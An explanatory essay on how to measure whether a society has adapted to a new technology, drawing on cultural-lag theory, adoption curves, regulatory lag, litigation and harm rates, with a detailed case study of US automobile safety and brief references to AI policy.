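# Measuring whether a society has adapted to a powerful new technology

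## What it means for a society to have adapted, and what can be measured

A society adapts to a technology when its laws, institutions, products and everyday habits change so that the technology does less harm for a given amount of use. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have studied this process for about a century under several names. Its results include speed limits and the compensation schemes that industrial countries set up for injured factory workers. When governments or companies slow a technology down on the grounds that society needs time to prepare, someone has to check whether it did prepare and whether that helped.

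### The idea of a lag

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn gave the best-known early account of the problem in 1922. He distinguished a society's material culture (its tools, machines, factories and raw materials) from its "adaptive culture", the rules and customs by which people manage those things. He argued that in modern times material conditions usually change first and the adaptive culture follows years or decades later. He called this delay a cultural lag.

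Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent, and nineteenth-century courts excused the employer if a fellow employee had caused the accident. These rules did little harm while accidents were rare. Ogburn wanted to know when that had changed, but nobody had counted accidents in 1870. He estimated 3,500 deaths for that year by applying a death rate of one per thousand, which he had worked out from 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs. He concluded that the country had needed a better system since some time between 1850 and 1870. By about 1915 most industrial states had laws that paid injured workers almost automatically, and he put the lag at half a century.

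The weak point is the starting date, because Ogburn chose the year by which a country ought to have changed its law, and nothing in the figures determines it. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the hypothesis, records that critics attacked it as subjective, and argues that it survived because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis, partly for selective bias and partly because it assumes that the parts of a culture should be in harmony and that change tends towards improvement. Ogburn did have one comparison that relied less on his own judgement. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, while most American states did not do so until the 1910s.

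In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same delay from the decision-maker's position. Early on, a government can still steer a technology but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. But, as he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He advised preferring technologies whose faults people can find and correct, and keeping several options open. For instance, many small plants leave more room to change course than a few very large ones.

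Lawyers usually call the law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote in 2011 that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. This left some new products under outdated rules and others under none. He saw two basic solutions, slowing the science or speeding up the law.

*Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (2023) sets out seven criticisms of the claim that policy lags behind technology, with information technology in the United States as the main case. Bennett Moses, a legal scholar in Sydney, doubts that "technology neutral" drafting can solve the problem. She proposes a different goal, a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly and effectively as they evolve. This goal concerns how well the law works, regardless of how fast it changes, which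 is closer to something a researcher could measure.

### A definition that holds use constant

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Capability is what the technology can do, and diffusion is how widely people have access to it. The definition is precise enough to test, and though written for AI, it works equally well for cars. They compare it to the split in climate policy between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway.

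Adaptation has to be judged with both the technology's capabilities and its level of use held fixed, because harm can fall for other reasons. If a company removes a dangerous feature, harm drops because the technology now does less. If half the public gives the technology up, harm drops because there is less use. Neither change means that people have learned to live with it. Harm can also rise in a country that is adapting quickly, because use can grow faster than safety improves.

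Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a series of steps in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm and then wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends tailored emails to trick employees into giving access to a company's systems. The company can make staff addresses hard to find (avoidance), train staff and restrict access to sensitive files (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gets less of value (remedy). Workers' compensation was a remedy in this sense, and it also gave employers a reason to prevent accidents because they had to pay for them.

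A good record is weak evidence that expected harm is low when the possible harms are rare and very large. A country may go ten years without a disaster because it prepared well or because it was lucky, and the record looks the same. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* uses without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so a million uses without harm are compatible with a rate of three harms per million.

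Safety features built into products are also hard to classify. Bernardi and colleagues give the airbag as an example of an invention that helps society adapt, but they class an AI model's refusal of dangerous requests as a change in capability, even though both are changes to the product. For comparisons between cars, cards and software, it seems sensible to count a safety feature as adaptation if people can still do the same things with the product, and as a change in capability if they cannot, although some cases will fall in between.

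Adaptation also differs from the capacity to adapt, which Bernardi and colleagues call resilience and which national readiness scores are meant to measure in advance. The discussion below covers adaptation that has already happened, for which researchers have five main kinds of evidence.

### Adoption curves

An adoption curve plots the share of people, households or firms that use a technology over time. It supplies the figure that the definition holds constant, so an error here spreads into everything else. Ever since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957, economists have tended to fit an S-shaped, or logistic, curve:

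Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

Y(t) is the share of adopters at time t, δ₁ is the ceiling it approaches, δ₃ is the speed of adoption, and δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later. The curve is symmetric around the moment when adoption reaches half its ceiling, at t = −δ₂/δ₃ (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*). For a hypothetical technology with a ceiling of 80%, δ₂ = −5 and δ₃ = 0.5, adoption is about 4% in year 4, 40% in year 10 and 76% in year 16.

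A forecaster in year 4 cannot tell whether adoption will level off at 40% or 80%. The curve with the 80% ceiling is at 3.8% that year, and a curve with the same speed, a 40% ceiling and δ₂ = −4.3 is at 3.6%, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary survey.

The share of adopters also leaves out how much each adopter uses the technology. Economists call the share the extensive margin and the amount of use the intensive margin. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic path once the data include intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in when technologies arrived but widened in how intensively they were used.

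The standard estimates of adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, come from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). Because good records of first use are scarce, they infer the adoption date from the later path of use. In their model, each new version of a technology adds less productivity as versions accumulate, so the curve of use over time bends, and the position of the bend gives the adoption date. The average lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries was 45 years. Their 2008 draft estimated 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average describes few individual technologies well. Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise for 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, with lags of 39 years for cars, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks.

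The recent figures overstate how much adoption has sped up. For 4G, Fink and colleagues count everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. A technology that appeared in 2009 cannot show a forty-year lag in data that end in 2023, so the cut-off accounts for part of the acceleration. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Comin and Hobijn found newer technologies arriving faster across the whole two centuries they studied, long before anything digital. Fink and colleagues also measure the lag from invention, which for electric cars means a General Motors prototype of 1973 and a lag of 37 years. Someone studying harm would start counting much later.

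### Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival and the first rules written for it, or the first enforcement of those rules. The result depends on which two dates are chosen. In Ogburn's own case, the lag is 79 years if it runs from 1841, when an American employer first pleaded in court that a fellow worker was to blame, to 1920, when 40 states had compensation laws in force. It is 42 years if it runs from 1870 to the beginning of 1912, when five states had them. Maryland passed a limited scheme as early as 1902, but it turned out to be unconstitutional, and whether to count it as the first law is a matter of judgment.

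The end date is especially hard to pin down where older general law already applies. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, on top of consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. On that view, the lag before a dedicated AI statute is a poor measure of whether anyone governs AI. The paper also compares a regulator who waits to an investor who holds an option, since rules written later can draw on better information, though it concedes that waiting leaves companies uncertain. A long lag may therefore reflect either neglect or a deliberate decision to wait.

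Measuring in calendar years also ignores how fast a technology spreads. In the invented example above, 22% of people already use the technology when a law takes effect in year 8. If the speed doubles to δ₃ = 1 and everything else stays the same, 76% do. This figure, adoption at first law, is usually more informative than the number of years because it indicates how many habits and business models the rules have to disturb, though it still depends on which law counts as the first. Neither measure shows how good the rules are. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about AI policy in general, arguing that people count "governance inputs", such as rules, when they should measure outcomes.

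### Lawsuits

When a technology is new, nobody is sure how courts will treat it. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, model past decisions as a stock of capital that yields information and loses value as conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee. A new technology speeds up this loss. As courts decide new cases, the stock recovers, and the two sides of a dispute come to predict similar results and settle to avoid the cost of a trial. A rise and then a fall in lawsuits could therefore mark the years in which the law adapts to the technology.

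A simple condition sits behind this. Let J be the damages at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling. The plaintiff puts the chance of the plaintiff winning at Pₚ and the defendant puts the same chance at P_d. They go to trial when

Pₚ − P_d > (C − S)/J

With damages of $100,000, trial costs of $40,000 and settlement costs of $10,000, the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning must differ by more than 30 percentage points before a trial makes sense. If they differ by less, there is a settlement that both sides prefer to going to court.

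In 1984 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that plaintiffs' win rate at trial can hide a large change in the law, because clear cases tend to settle and close ones go to trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, illustrates this with an example in which both sides misjudge the facts a little. If the plaintiff thinks the case sits exactly on the line between liable and not liable, and the defendant thinks it sits one standard deviation to the not-liable side, they put the plaintiff's chances at 50% and 16%, a gap large enough for a trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case is two standard deviations to the not-liable side, and the defendant thinks three, they put the chances at about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. If a legislature then makes the law much harsher on defendants, the claims that have become clear winners settle, the trials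 gather around the new line, and plaintiffs may still win about half of them.

Klerman and Lee find strong support for the basic claim that tried cases are not a random sample. When experts reviewed medical malpractice files, they found that 10% of the claims involving a real error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one. There is less support for the more famous prediction that plaintiffs win about 50% of trials, and Klerman and Lee call the claim that win rates permit no inferences at all largely false. Priest and Klein assumed that around 99% of American cases settle, but the rate is closer to two-thirds, and in many other countries it is 20% or lower, so selection does not remove all the information from win rates. They are still a poor guide, and are useful only alongside information about the cases that settled.

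Counting lawsuits avoids the problem of win rates, but a low count may mean either that the law is clear or that injured people have given up. In New York in the decade before workers' compensation, insurers paid on about one injury report in eight, and workers received nothing in 44% of the 902 accidents that the state's Labor Department studied. According to Ogburn, the law was failing badly in those years, and many of its failures never reached a judge.

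### Harm rates

A harm rate divides harm by exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur: deaths per 100 million miles, say, or fraud per dollar spent by card. Of the five measures it comes closest to Bernardi and colleagues' definition, because the division takes out growth in use. Total harm is the product of three numbers:

harm = users × uses per user × harm per use

Here is an invented technology at two dates, with an alternative version of the later one.

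| | Users | Uses per user | Harms per million uses | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 million | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Later | 100 million | 100 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Later, with lighter use by newcomers | 100 million | 28 | 0.2 | 560 |

Between the first two rows, the rate falls by 80% but total harm doubles. At the old rate, 100 million users would have suffered 10,000 harms, so by the definition this society has adapted a good deal. But users rose tenfold, and the rate would have had to fall by 90% to keep total harm from rising. The last row assumes that the 90 million new users use the technology only 20 times each, which lowers the average to 28. Total harm is then almost half lower than in the first row. A researcher with a good count of users but no data on how often they use the technology could not tell the second outcome from the third.

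The 80% fall might also have happened without any adaptation. Suppose the original 10 million users carry on as before and still suffer 1,000 harms, while the newcomers take up safer applications and suffer another 1,000 across their 9 billion uses. The overall rate is then 0.2 per million uses, the same as in the second row, although nobody has become safer. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the same kind of user doing the same kind of thing before and after.

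Ogburn had a rate of this kind for a group of iron and steel plants, where the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as compensation laws were spreading. He was cautious about attributing the fall to the laws, since companies also had their own reasons not to lose good workmen. The same caution applies whenever a rate falls soon after a law passes, because it may have been falling already. The most reliable evidence comes from natural experiments, in which one place changed its rules and a similar place did not. For AI, the numerator of such a rate is also hard to measure. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than tobacco's, so investigators may never record it.

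### Surveys of norms and behaviour

Much adaptation consists of habit, which is usually measured by survey. Pollsters ask a sample of people what they do with a technology, what they think others should do, and how worried they are, then weight the answers to match the population. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a 50% answer is about 3 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is over 4 points, which is larger than many reported shifts in opinion.

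Larger shifts in survey answers can also mislead. People under-report conduct that a law has just forbidden, so after a ban, reported use may fall by more than actual use. Worry may fall because the technology has become safer or because people have got used to the harm. What people approve of can also differ from what they do. Ogburn described a subway company that wanted passengers to board by the end doors and leave by the centre ones, and gave up partly because so many people would have had to change a habit. The company would have learned more by watching the doors than from any questionnaire. For software, the closest equivalent is the operator's own logs, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI companies to report aggregate usage.

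### Judging a policy of buying time

Buying time means slowing the spread or development of a technology so that people can prepare defences, rules or habits. Bernardi and colleagues recommend one version, staged release, in which a company opens a system to a few users before the rest. Such a policy worked if it delayed the spread, people used the time to prepare, and total harm fell instead of just coming later.

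An official delay may not delay actual use, because people can cross a border, borrow an account or switch to a similar product. To measure a delay's effect, adoption should be compared with what it would have been without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so the best stand-in is again a similar place without the delay. Restrictions on developers also lose their effect as costs fall. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Some writers on AI policy call the interval before a capability becomes cheap and common an "adaptation buffer".

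Evidence that people used a delay would be a list of things that existed at its end, did not exist at its start, and would not have existed without it, such as a patch, a trained inspectorate, or a rule in force. It helps if the policy included an exit test, a condition set in advance that ends the pause once met. Time by itself does little. Bernardi and colleagues note that countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Collingridge's dilemma raises a deeper problem, because if harm shows up only through use, a pause that stops all use also stops people from learning about the harm. Staged release partly solves this, provided that early users resemble later ones and someone records the harms.

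Whether harm appears to have fallen or only been postponed depends on the period studied. If a technology causes 1,000 harms in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 3,000 in every later year, a one-year delay with no preparation shifts the whole series back by a year. After four years the total is 6,000 instead of 9,000, which looks like a success, but the difference never exceeds 3,000, and from the fourth year on harm occurs at the same rate as it would have without the delay. If people had also used the year to build defences that cut the rate by a fifth, the total after four years would be 4,800, and the gap would widen by 600 every year after that. In both cases, the technology's benefits also arrive a year late.

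## Automobiles in the United States

Car crashes have killed about 3.5 million people in the United States, according to Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom (*Engstrom on Cars and Torts*, Legal History Blog, 2018). Federal and private bodies have records of these deaths going back more than a century, so the car allows a much longer test of the five measures than any recent technology.

### Registrations and mileage

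The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900, 468,500 in 1910, 9.2 million in 1920 and 26.7 million in 1930. Adoption means the share of households that have a vehicle, which registrations don't measure directly. The agency's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) separates cars from trucks and gives 23.0 million cars for 1930, when the country had about 30 million households, so at most 77% of households owned a car that year. The true share was lower because some families had two cars and businesses owned others.

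Growth in vehicle registrations almost stopped between 1929 and 1930, when the country added only 45,000, and by 1933 the Depression had cut the total by 2.6 million. Someone fitting an S-shaped curve to the data at that point could reasonably have estimated a ceiling near 27 million vehicles. In 2024 there were 297.5 million, or about seven for every eight people.

The early mileage figures are unreliable. Dividing the federal mileage for 1900 by the number of vehicles gives 12,500 miles each, more than the average vehicle covered in 2024, even though few roads outside cities had a hard surface in 1900. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation that has tracked crashes since 1913, treats 1923 as the first year with an estimate of miles driven. Death rates per mile for earlier years are reconstructions, much like Ogburn's figure for industrial deaths in 1870, so starting in 1923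 is safer.

### From speed limits to seat-belt laws

Connecticut passed the first state speed limit for cars in 1901, 12 miles per hour in towns and 15 elsewhere. Massachusetts and Missouri required drivers to hold licences from 1903, though applicants did not then have to show that they could drive. Rhode Island introduced a driving test in 1908. South Dakota did not require licences until 1954.

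A 1913 *New York World* editorial, quoted in Shill (2021), complained of the car that "we make no effective laws against its misuse", although Connecticut had adopted a speed limit twelve years earlier. Most towns had few police officers, and the officers had no reliable way to measure a car's speed.

For the next half-century the states regulated drivers and left vehicle design largely to manufacturers. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked that arrangement, and in 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set standards for new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968 and covered such things as seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash, and dual brakes. New York became the first state to require adults to wear seat belts at the end of 1984. Most others followed, but New Hampshire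 still has no such law for adults.

The table lists these laws with the number of cars in the country at the time. The last column uses rounded Census household counts and overstates ownership because some households had more than one car.

| Law | In force | Cars in the country | Cars per 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, Connecticut | 1901 | 14,800 | 0.1 |
| Driver's licence, Massachusetts and Missouri | 1903 | 32,920 | 0.2 |
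| Driving test, Rhode Island | 1908 | 194,400 | 1 |
| Compulsory insurance, Massachusetts | 1927 | 20.2 million | 70 |
| Federal standards for new cars | 1968 | 83.6 million | 140 |
| Seat-belt use, New York | 1984 | 128.2 million | 150 |

Lawmakers limited speed (first row) before one household in a thousand had a car, but they didn't set vehicle standards (fifth row) until about four in five had one, going by the 1960 and 1970 censuses. A town could limit speed with a sign and a policeman, while vehicle standards needed crash research and a national agency. Because the standards applied only to new cars, they took more than a decade to spread through the fleet.

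### Claims, insurance and settlement

Courts had to decide whether a car was inherently dangerous, like a wild animal, which would make its owner liable for any harm it did. Most decided it was not, and a Georgia judge remarked in 1907 that people should fear the ferocity of drivers, not of cars. Injured people therefore had to prove that a driver had been careless. The anthropologist Jain argues that early classifications like this shaped which injuries Americans came to regard as acceptable.

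Manufacturers were also protected because a buyer could usually sue only the dealer who sold the car. Donald MacPherson's Buick crashed when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use its product, if the product would be dangerous when badly made. Courts in other states adopted the rule over the following decades.

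Other car cases show how quickly a precedent could lose its value, as Landes and Posner's model predicts for a new technology. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a driver who could not see along the track at a crossing might have to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, it abandoned that as a general rule because a train could arrive while the driver walked back to the car. On Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship, a review of Engstrom's work lists both cases and *MacPherson* among the car decisions that are a standard part of teaching accident law.

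For most victims, the harder problem was collecting any money. The magazine Actuarial Review describes one case. In August 1921 a Packard struck Kunigunde Scholing, an immigrant on holiday in the Catskills, as she walked along a road at dusk, and she died three weeks later. Her widower sued the car's owner for $50,000. A jury awarded $9,000, but the owner won a new trial, and a second jury cleared him. Insurers had sold motor policies since 1898, but drivers did not have to buy one, so even a plaintiff who won might face a defendant who had no money to pay.

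Connecticut tried a partial remedy in 1925, and New York followed in 1929. Drivers who failed to pay a judgment lost their licences until they could show that they could pay for a future accident. The rule applied only after someone had already gone unpaid, and few lawyers would sue a penniless driver. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory from 1927, but insurers opposed compulsory insurance because they feared political control of their prices, and New York did not adopt it until 1956.

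In 1932 a committee based at Columbia University reported on thousands of accidents. Victims usually received some money if the driver was insured, but usually nothing if he was not. The committee proposed a scheme like workers' compensation that would pay victims regardless of fault, but no state adopted it. *The Inevitability of Aggregate Settlement* draws on the same study to report that lawyers took more than a quarter of the money in 94 of the 186 cases where the fee was known.

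Settlement became routine anyway, through practice more than law. *The Inevitability of Aggregate Settlement* (2004) describes how this had already happened with workplace injuries. At one cotton mill, the insurer and the agents who represented injured workers dealt with each other repeatedly, learned what each kind of claim was worth, and settled by rule of thumb. Payments were smaller than a jury might have awarded, but more certain. Insurance adjusters and lawyers developed similar formulas for car crashes. In the early 1970s some states went further by introducing no-fault insurance, under which victims claim from their own insurer, but the movement stalled. Gifford (2018) argues in *Steam Locomotives, Autonomous Vehicles, and Accident Compensation* that routine settlement gave the remaining states something close to no-fault in practice.

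Litigation over cars should rise while the law is uncertain and fall as it settles, but the available counts do not show this pattern clearly. Private settlements leave few public records, so nobody has a full series of claims. The Insurance Research Council's *Estimating The Value of Increased Litigation* finds that vehicle lawsuits fell between 1994 and 2007, held steady until 2014 and then rose through 2023, although accidents were generally becoming less frequent. It estimates the extra payouts at $42.8 billion. Insurers fund the council and have an interest in the result. Even if the finding is right, changes in lawyers' advertising or in the size of awards could have caused the rise without any new uncertainty about the law.

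Lawsuits also helped expose defects, which a count does not capture. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents' lawyer found that the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Federal regulators had data showing a suspicious pattern of airbag failures but had not acted on it. General Motors later paid a fine and set up a compensation scheme.

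### Deaths per mile

The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* puts the death rate at 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1923 and 1.38 in 2023, a fall of 93%. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, gives 1.26 for 2023 and 1.10 for 2025.

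The National Safety Council and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) use the same mileage but count different deaths. According to the Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*, the Council includes people who die within a year of the crash, while NHTSA stops at 30 days, which leaves out 800 to 1,000 people a year. The Council also includes deaths in driveways, car parks and other places off the public road, which add another 900 to 1,900. Together these differences account for at most 2,900 deaths a year, but the gap in 2024 was 3,535, with 42,789 deaths on the Council's count and 39,254 on NHTSA's. The rest probably comes from using different records, since the Council relies on death certificates and NHTSA starts from crashes that the police report.

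Mixing the federal and Council series produces false trends. Comparing the Council's 1.38 for 2023 with the federal 1.10 for 2025 would suggest a 20% improvement in two years, but the federal figures alone show 13%. The federal rate for 1923, 21.02, is higher than the Council's, although recent federal rates are always lower. The next table uses only federal figures.

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
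|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 85 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 270 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1967 | 964 | 51,559 | 5.35 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Total deaths rose until 1972 because driving grew faster than deaths per mile fell. Between 1923 and 1972, mileage multiplied by almost 15 while deaths per mile fell by 79%, so annual deaths tripled. Since then, deaths per mile have fallen faster than driving has grown. Fewer people died on the roads in 2025 than in 1937, despite about twelve times as much driving. At the 1923 rate, driving in 2025 would have killed nearly 700,000 people. That figure shows how far the rate has fallen, but it is a poor guide to lives saved because people would have driven less on such dangerous roads.

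Progress also reversed. The fatality rate rose from a low of 1.08 in 2014 to 1.19 in 2016, then fell to 1.11 by 2019. In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles, but traffic deaths rose 7%. The rate peaked at 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02.

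The recovery has done less for people outside cars, whom better protection for occupants does not help. According to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, pedestrian deaths fell from 7,516 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009, then rose to 7,593 in 2022 and were 7,080 in 2024. Total annual deaths rose by 5,371 between 2009 and 2024. Pedestrian deaths rose by 2,971 and motorcyclist deaths by 1,759, while deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell by 734. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of sport utility vehicles, whose high fronts strike a person's chest or head.

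### Belts and alcohol

Cars had seat belts for years before most people wore them. In the early 1980s, about fifteen years after the first federal standards, observers found only roughly one in seven front-seat occupants wearing one. The government had already tried to force people to wear them by requiring that 1974 models not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated the requirement, and Congress banned it before the end of 1974. State laws, police enforcement and publicity worked better. IIHS puts seat belt use at 91.2% in 2024, based on daytime observations of traffic.

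In 2024, about as many unbelted as belted people aged 13 and over died in cars and light trucks, although belted people outnumber unbelted ones by about ten to one in daytime traffic. Unbelted people were therefore roughly ten times as likely to die. A belt only about halves the risk of death in a given crash. The remaining factor of five or so arises because people who still don't wear belts tend to drive faster, later at night or after drinking. Careful drivers were probably the first to buckle up, so each early gain in belt use saved fewer lives than a simple calculation would predict.

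For drink-driving, too, the best evidence comes from measuring behaviour. In a series of national roadside surveys, researchers stopped drivers on weekend nights and asked for breath samples. In 1973, 7.5% had at least 0.08% alcohol in their blood, now the legal limit in nearly every state. By 2013–14 the share was 1.5%. Over that period bereaved parents founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (1980), Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21 (1984), and the states lowered their alcohol limits. Nobody knows how much of the change came from the law and how much from the growing stigma against driving drunk. Deaths in crashes with a driver over 0.08% fell proportionally less, from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 10,000 in 2019, which suggests that the people who still drive drunk are the more dangerous drivers.

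### What caused the fall

Much of the decline came before the federal government set any vehicle standards. The federal rate fell by an average of 3.1% a year between 1923 and 1967 and by 2.7% a year between 1967 and 2025. Crediting the 1966 act with the improvement since then requires explaining why the rate fell slightly faster before it.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, that the act had saved no lives overall. Engineering studies at the time implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would drive as they had before. A driver in a safer car faces less danger from going fast, and so may go faster. Serious crashes would have to become 20% more frequent for occupants to lose the whole benefit, and pedestrians, whom a padded dashboard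 doesn't protect, would then die more often.

Peltzman estimated how the death rate from 1947 to 1965 depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, then used those estimates to predict the rate after regulation. The actual figures were close to the prediction. There was some sign that fewer occupants and more pedestrians were dying, as offsetting behaviour would produce. A much cruder calculation with the federal series gives a similar result. The rate fell by 2.5% a year from 1947 to 1965, and extending that trend gives 4.43 for 1972, when the actual rate was 4.41.

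However, the answer depends heavily on the years chosen. The rate stopped falling in 1961 and rose from 4.92 to 5.50 by 1966, as the large generation born after the war began to drive. If that rise was the new trend, the fall after 1966 looks like a success for regulation. The same 2.5% line gives 1.51 for 2014, when the actual rate was 1.08, and 1.17 for 2024, when it was 1.19. Measured against that line, half a century of safety policy looks very effective in 2014 and useless in 2024. A trend line is a poor counterfactual because it doesn't identify what kept the rate falling, which may include later regulation.

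Leon Robertson, an epidemiologist, objected that Peltzman's totals included motorcycles and trucks, which the new standards for cars did not cover. In a 1981 study, he compared cars built before and after the standards while both were on the road, rather than relying on a national trend. He estimated that regulation had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978, and found no sign of extra pedestrian deaths. One weakness of this comparison is that people who buy newer cars may drive differently from those who keep old ones.

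Seat-belt laws offered a better test because states passed them at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), compared states over time and found that higher belt use reduced total deaths. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless, though they estimated that belts saved considerably fewer lives than the federal government said. Overall, the evidence is against the idea that riskier driving cancels out the whole benefit of safety devices. Some drivers probably do become less careful, but the amount may depend on whether they notice the device; few drive faster because their car has a collapsible steering column, for example.

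Federal estimates of lives saved cannot settle the dispute, because the method assumes that driving does not change. NHTSA (2015) starts with actual crash deaths and calculates how many more people would have died if the vehicles had lacked their safety technology. It estimates that the technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a total of more than 860,000 for 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone.

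*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) is the technical report behind the announcement. It separates what manufacturers did voluntarily from what federal standards forced them to do, and attributes 63% of the benefits to the standards. If deaths divide in the same proportion, the standards prevented about 540,000 of the 860,000 deaths that the announcement credits them with preventing. The report also credits the public's increasing use of seat belts that cars already had.

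Adding the 40,000 deaths that vehicle technology is estimated to have prevented in 2019 to the actual total gives a death rate of about 2.3 per 100 million miles instead of 1.1. The rate in 1967 was 5.35, so other changes must have cut it by more than half, and vehicle technology roughly halved what was left. The other changes probably include faster emergency care, less drinking, more experienced drivers, graduated licences that later restricted new drivers, and better roads, especially interstate highways, which keep opposing traffic apart. The amount and kind of driving also matter. Deaths fell by 16% in 1974, after the oil embargo and a new national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and by 17% between 2007 and 2009, during a recession, though mileage fell by only about 2.5% each time. People seem to give up the riskiest trips first when fuel or money is short.

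Leonard Evans, a physicist who had worked for decades at General Motors, reported in *Traffic Safety* (2004) that traffic deaths fell by 16% in the United States between 1979 and 2002, compared with 46% in Great Britain, 50% in Canada and 51% in Australia. If the United States had matched these similar countries, about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died over those years. Growth in driving cannot explain the difference from Britain, because traffic nearly doubled in both countries over the period.

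Evans blamed an American focus on the vehicle and on suing its makers, rather than on changing how people drive. The timing gives this some support. The Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970, and Britain did so for front seats in 1983. Australian police also tested drivers for alcohol at random, which American courts allow only within limits. But other countries also differ in their roads, licensing ages, public transport and vehicle sizes, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences. It does show that a falling death rate is an easy standard to meet. Deaths per mile in the United States fell 55% between 1979 and 2002, which was good adaptation compared with its own past, but several countries did much better.

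### Harm that the death rate misses

Deaths are the easiest harm to count. For 2024, the National Safety Council estimates 4.9 million injuries that needed medical attention, while the federal agency estimates 2.4 million injuries. Neither total includes people harmed by cars outside of crashes.

In 1923 American companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking. Workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning the next year, and the companies briefly suspended sales. In 1926, after a study lasting only a few months, a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades the industry paid for most of that research. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency began to phase lead out, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The ban on selling leaded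 petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, a lag of 73 years from its introduction.

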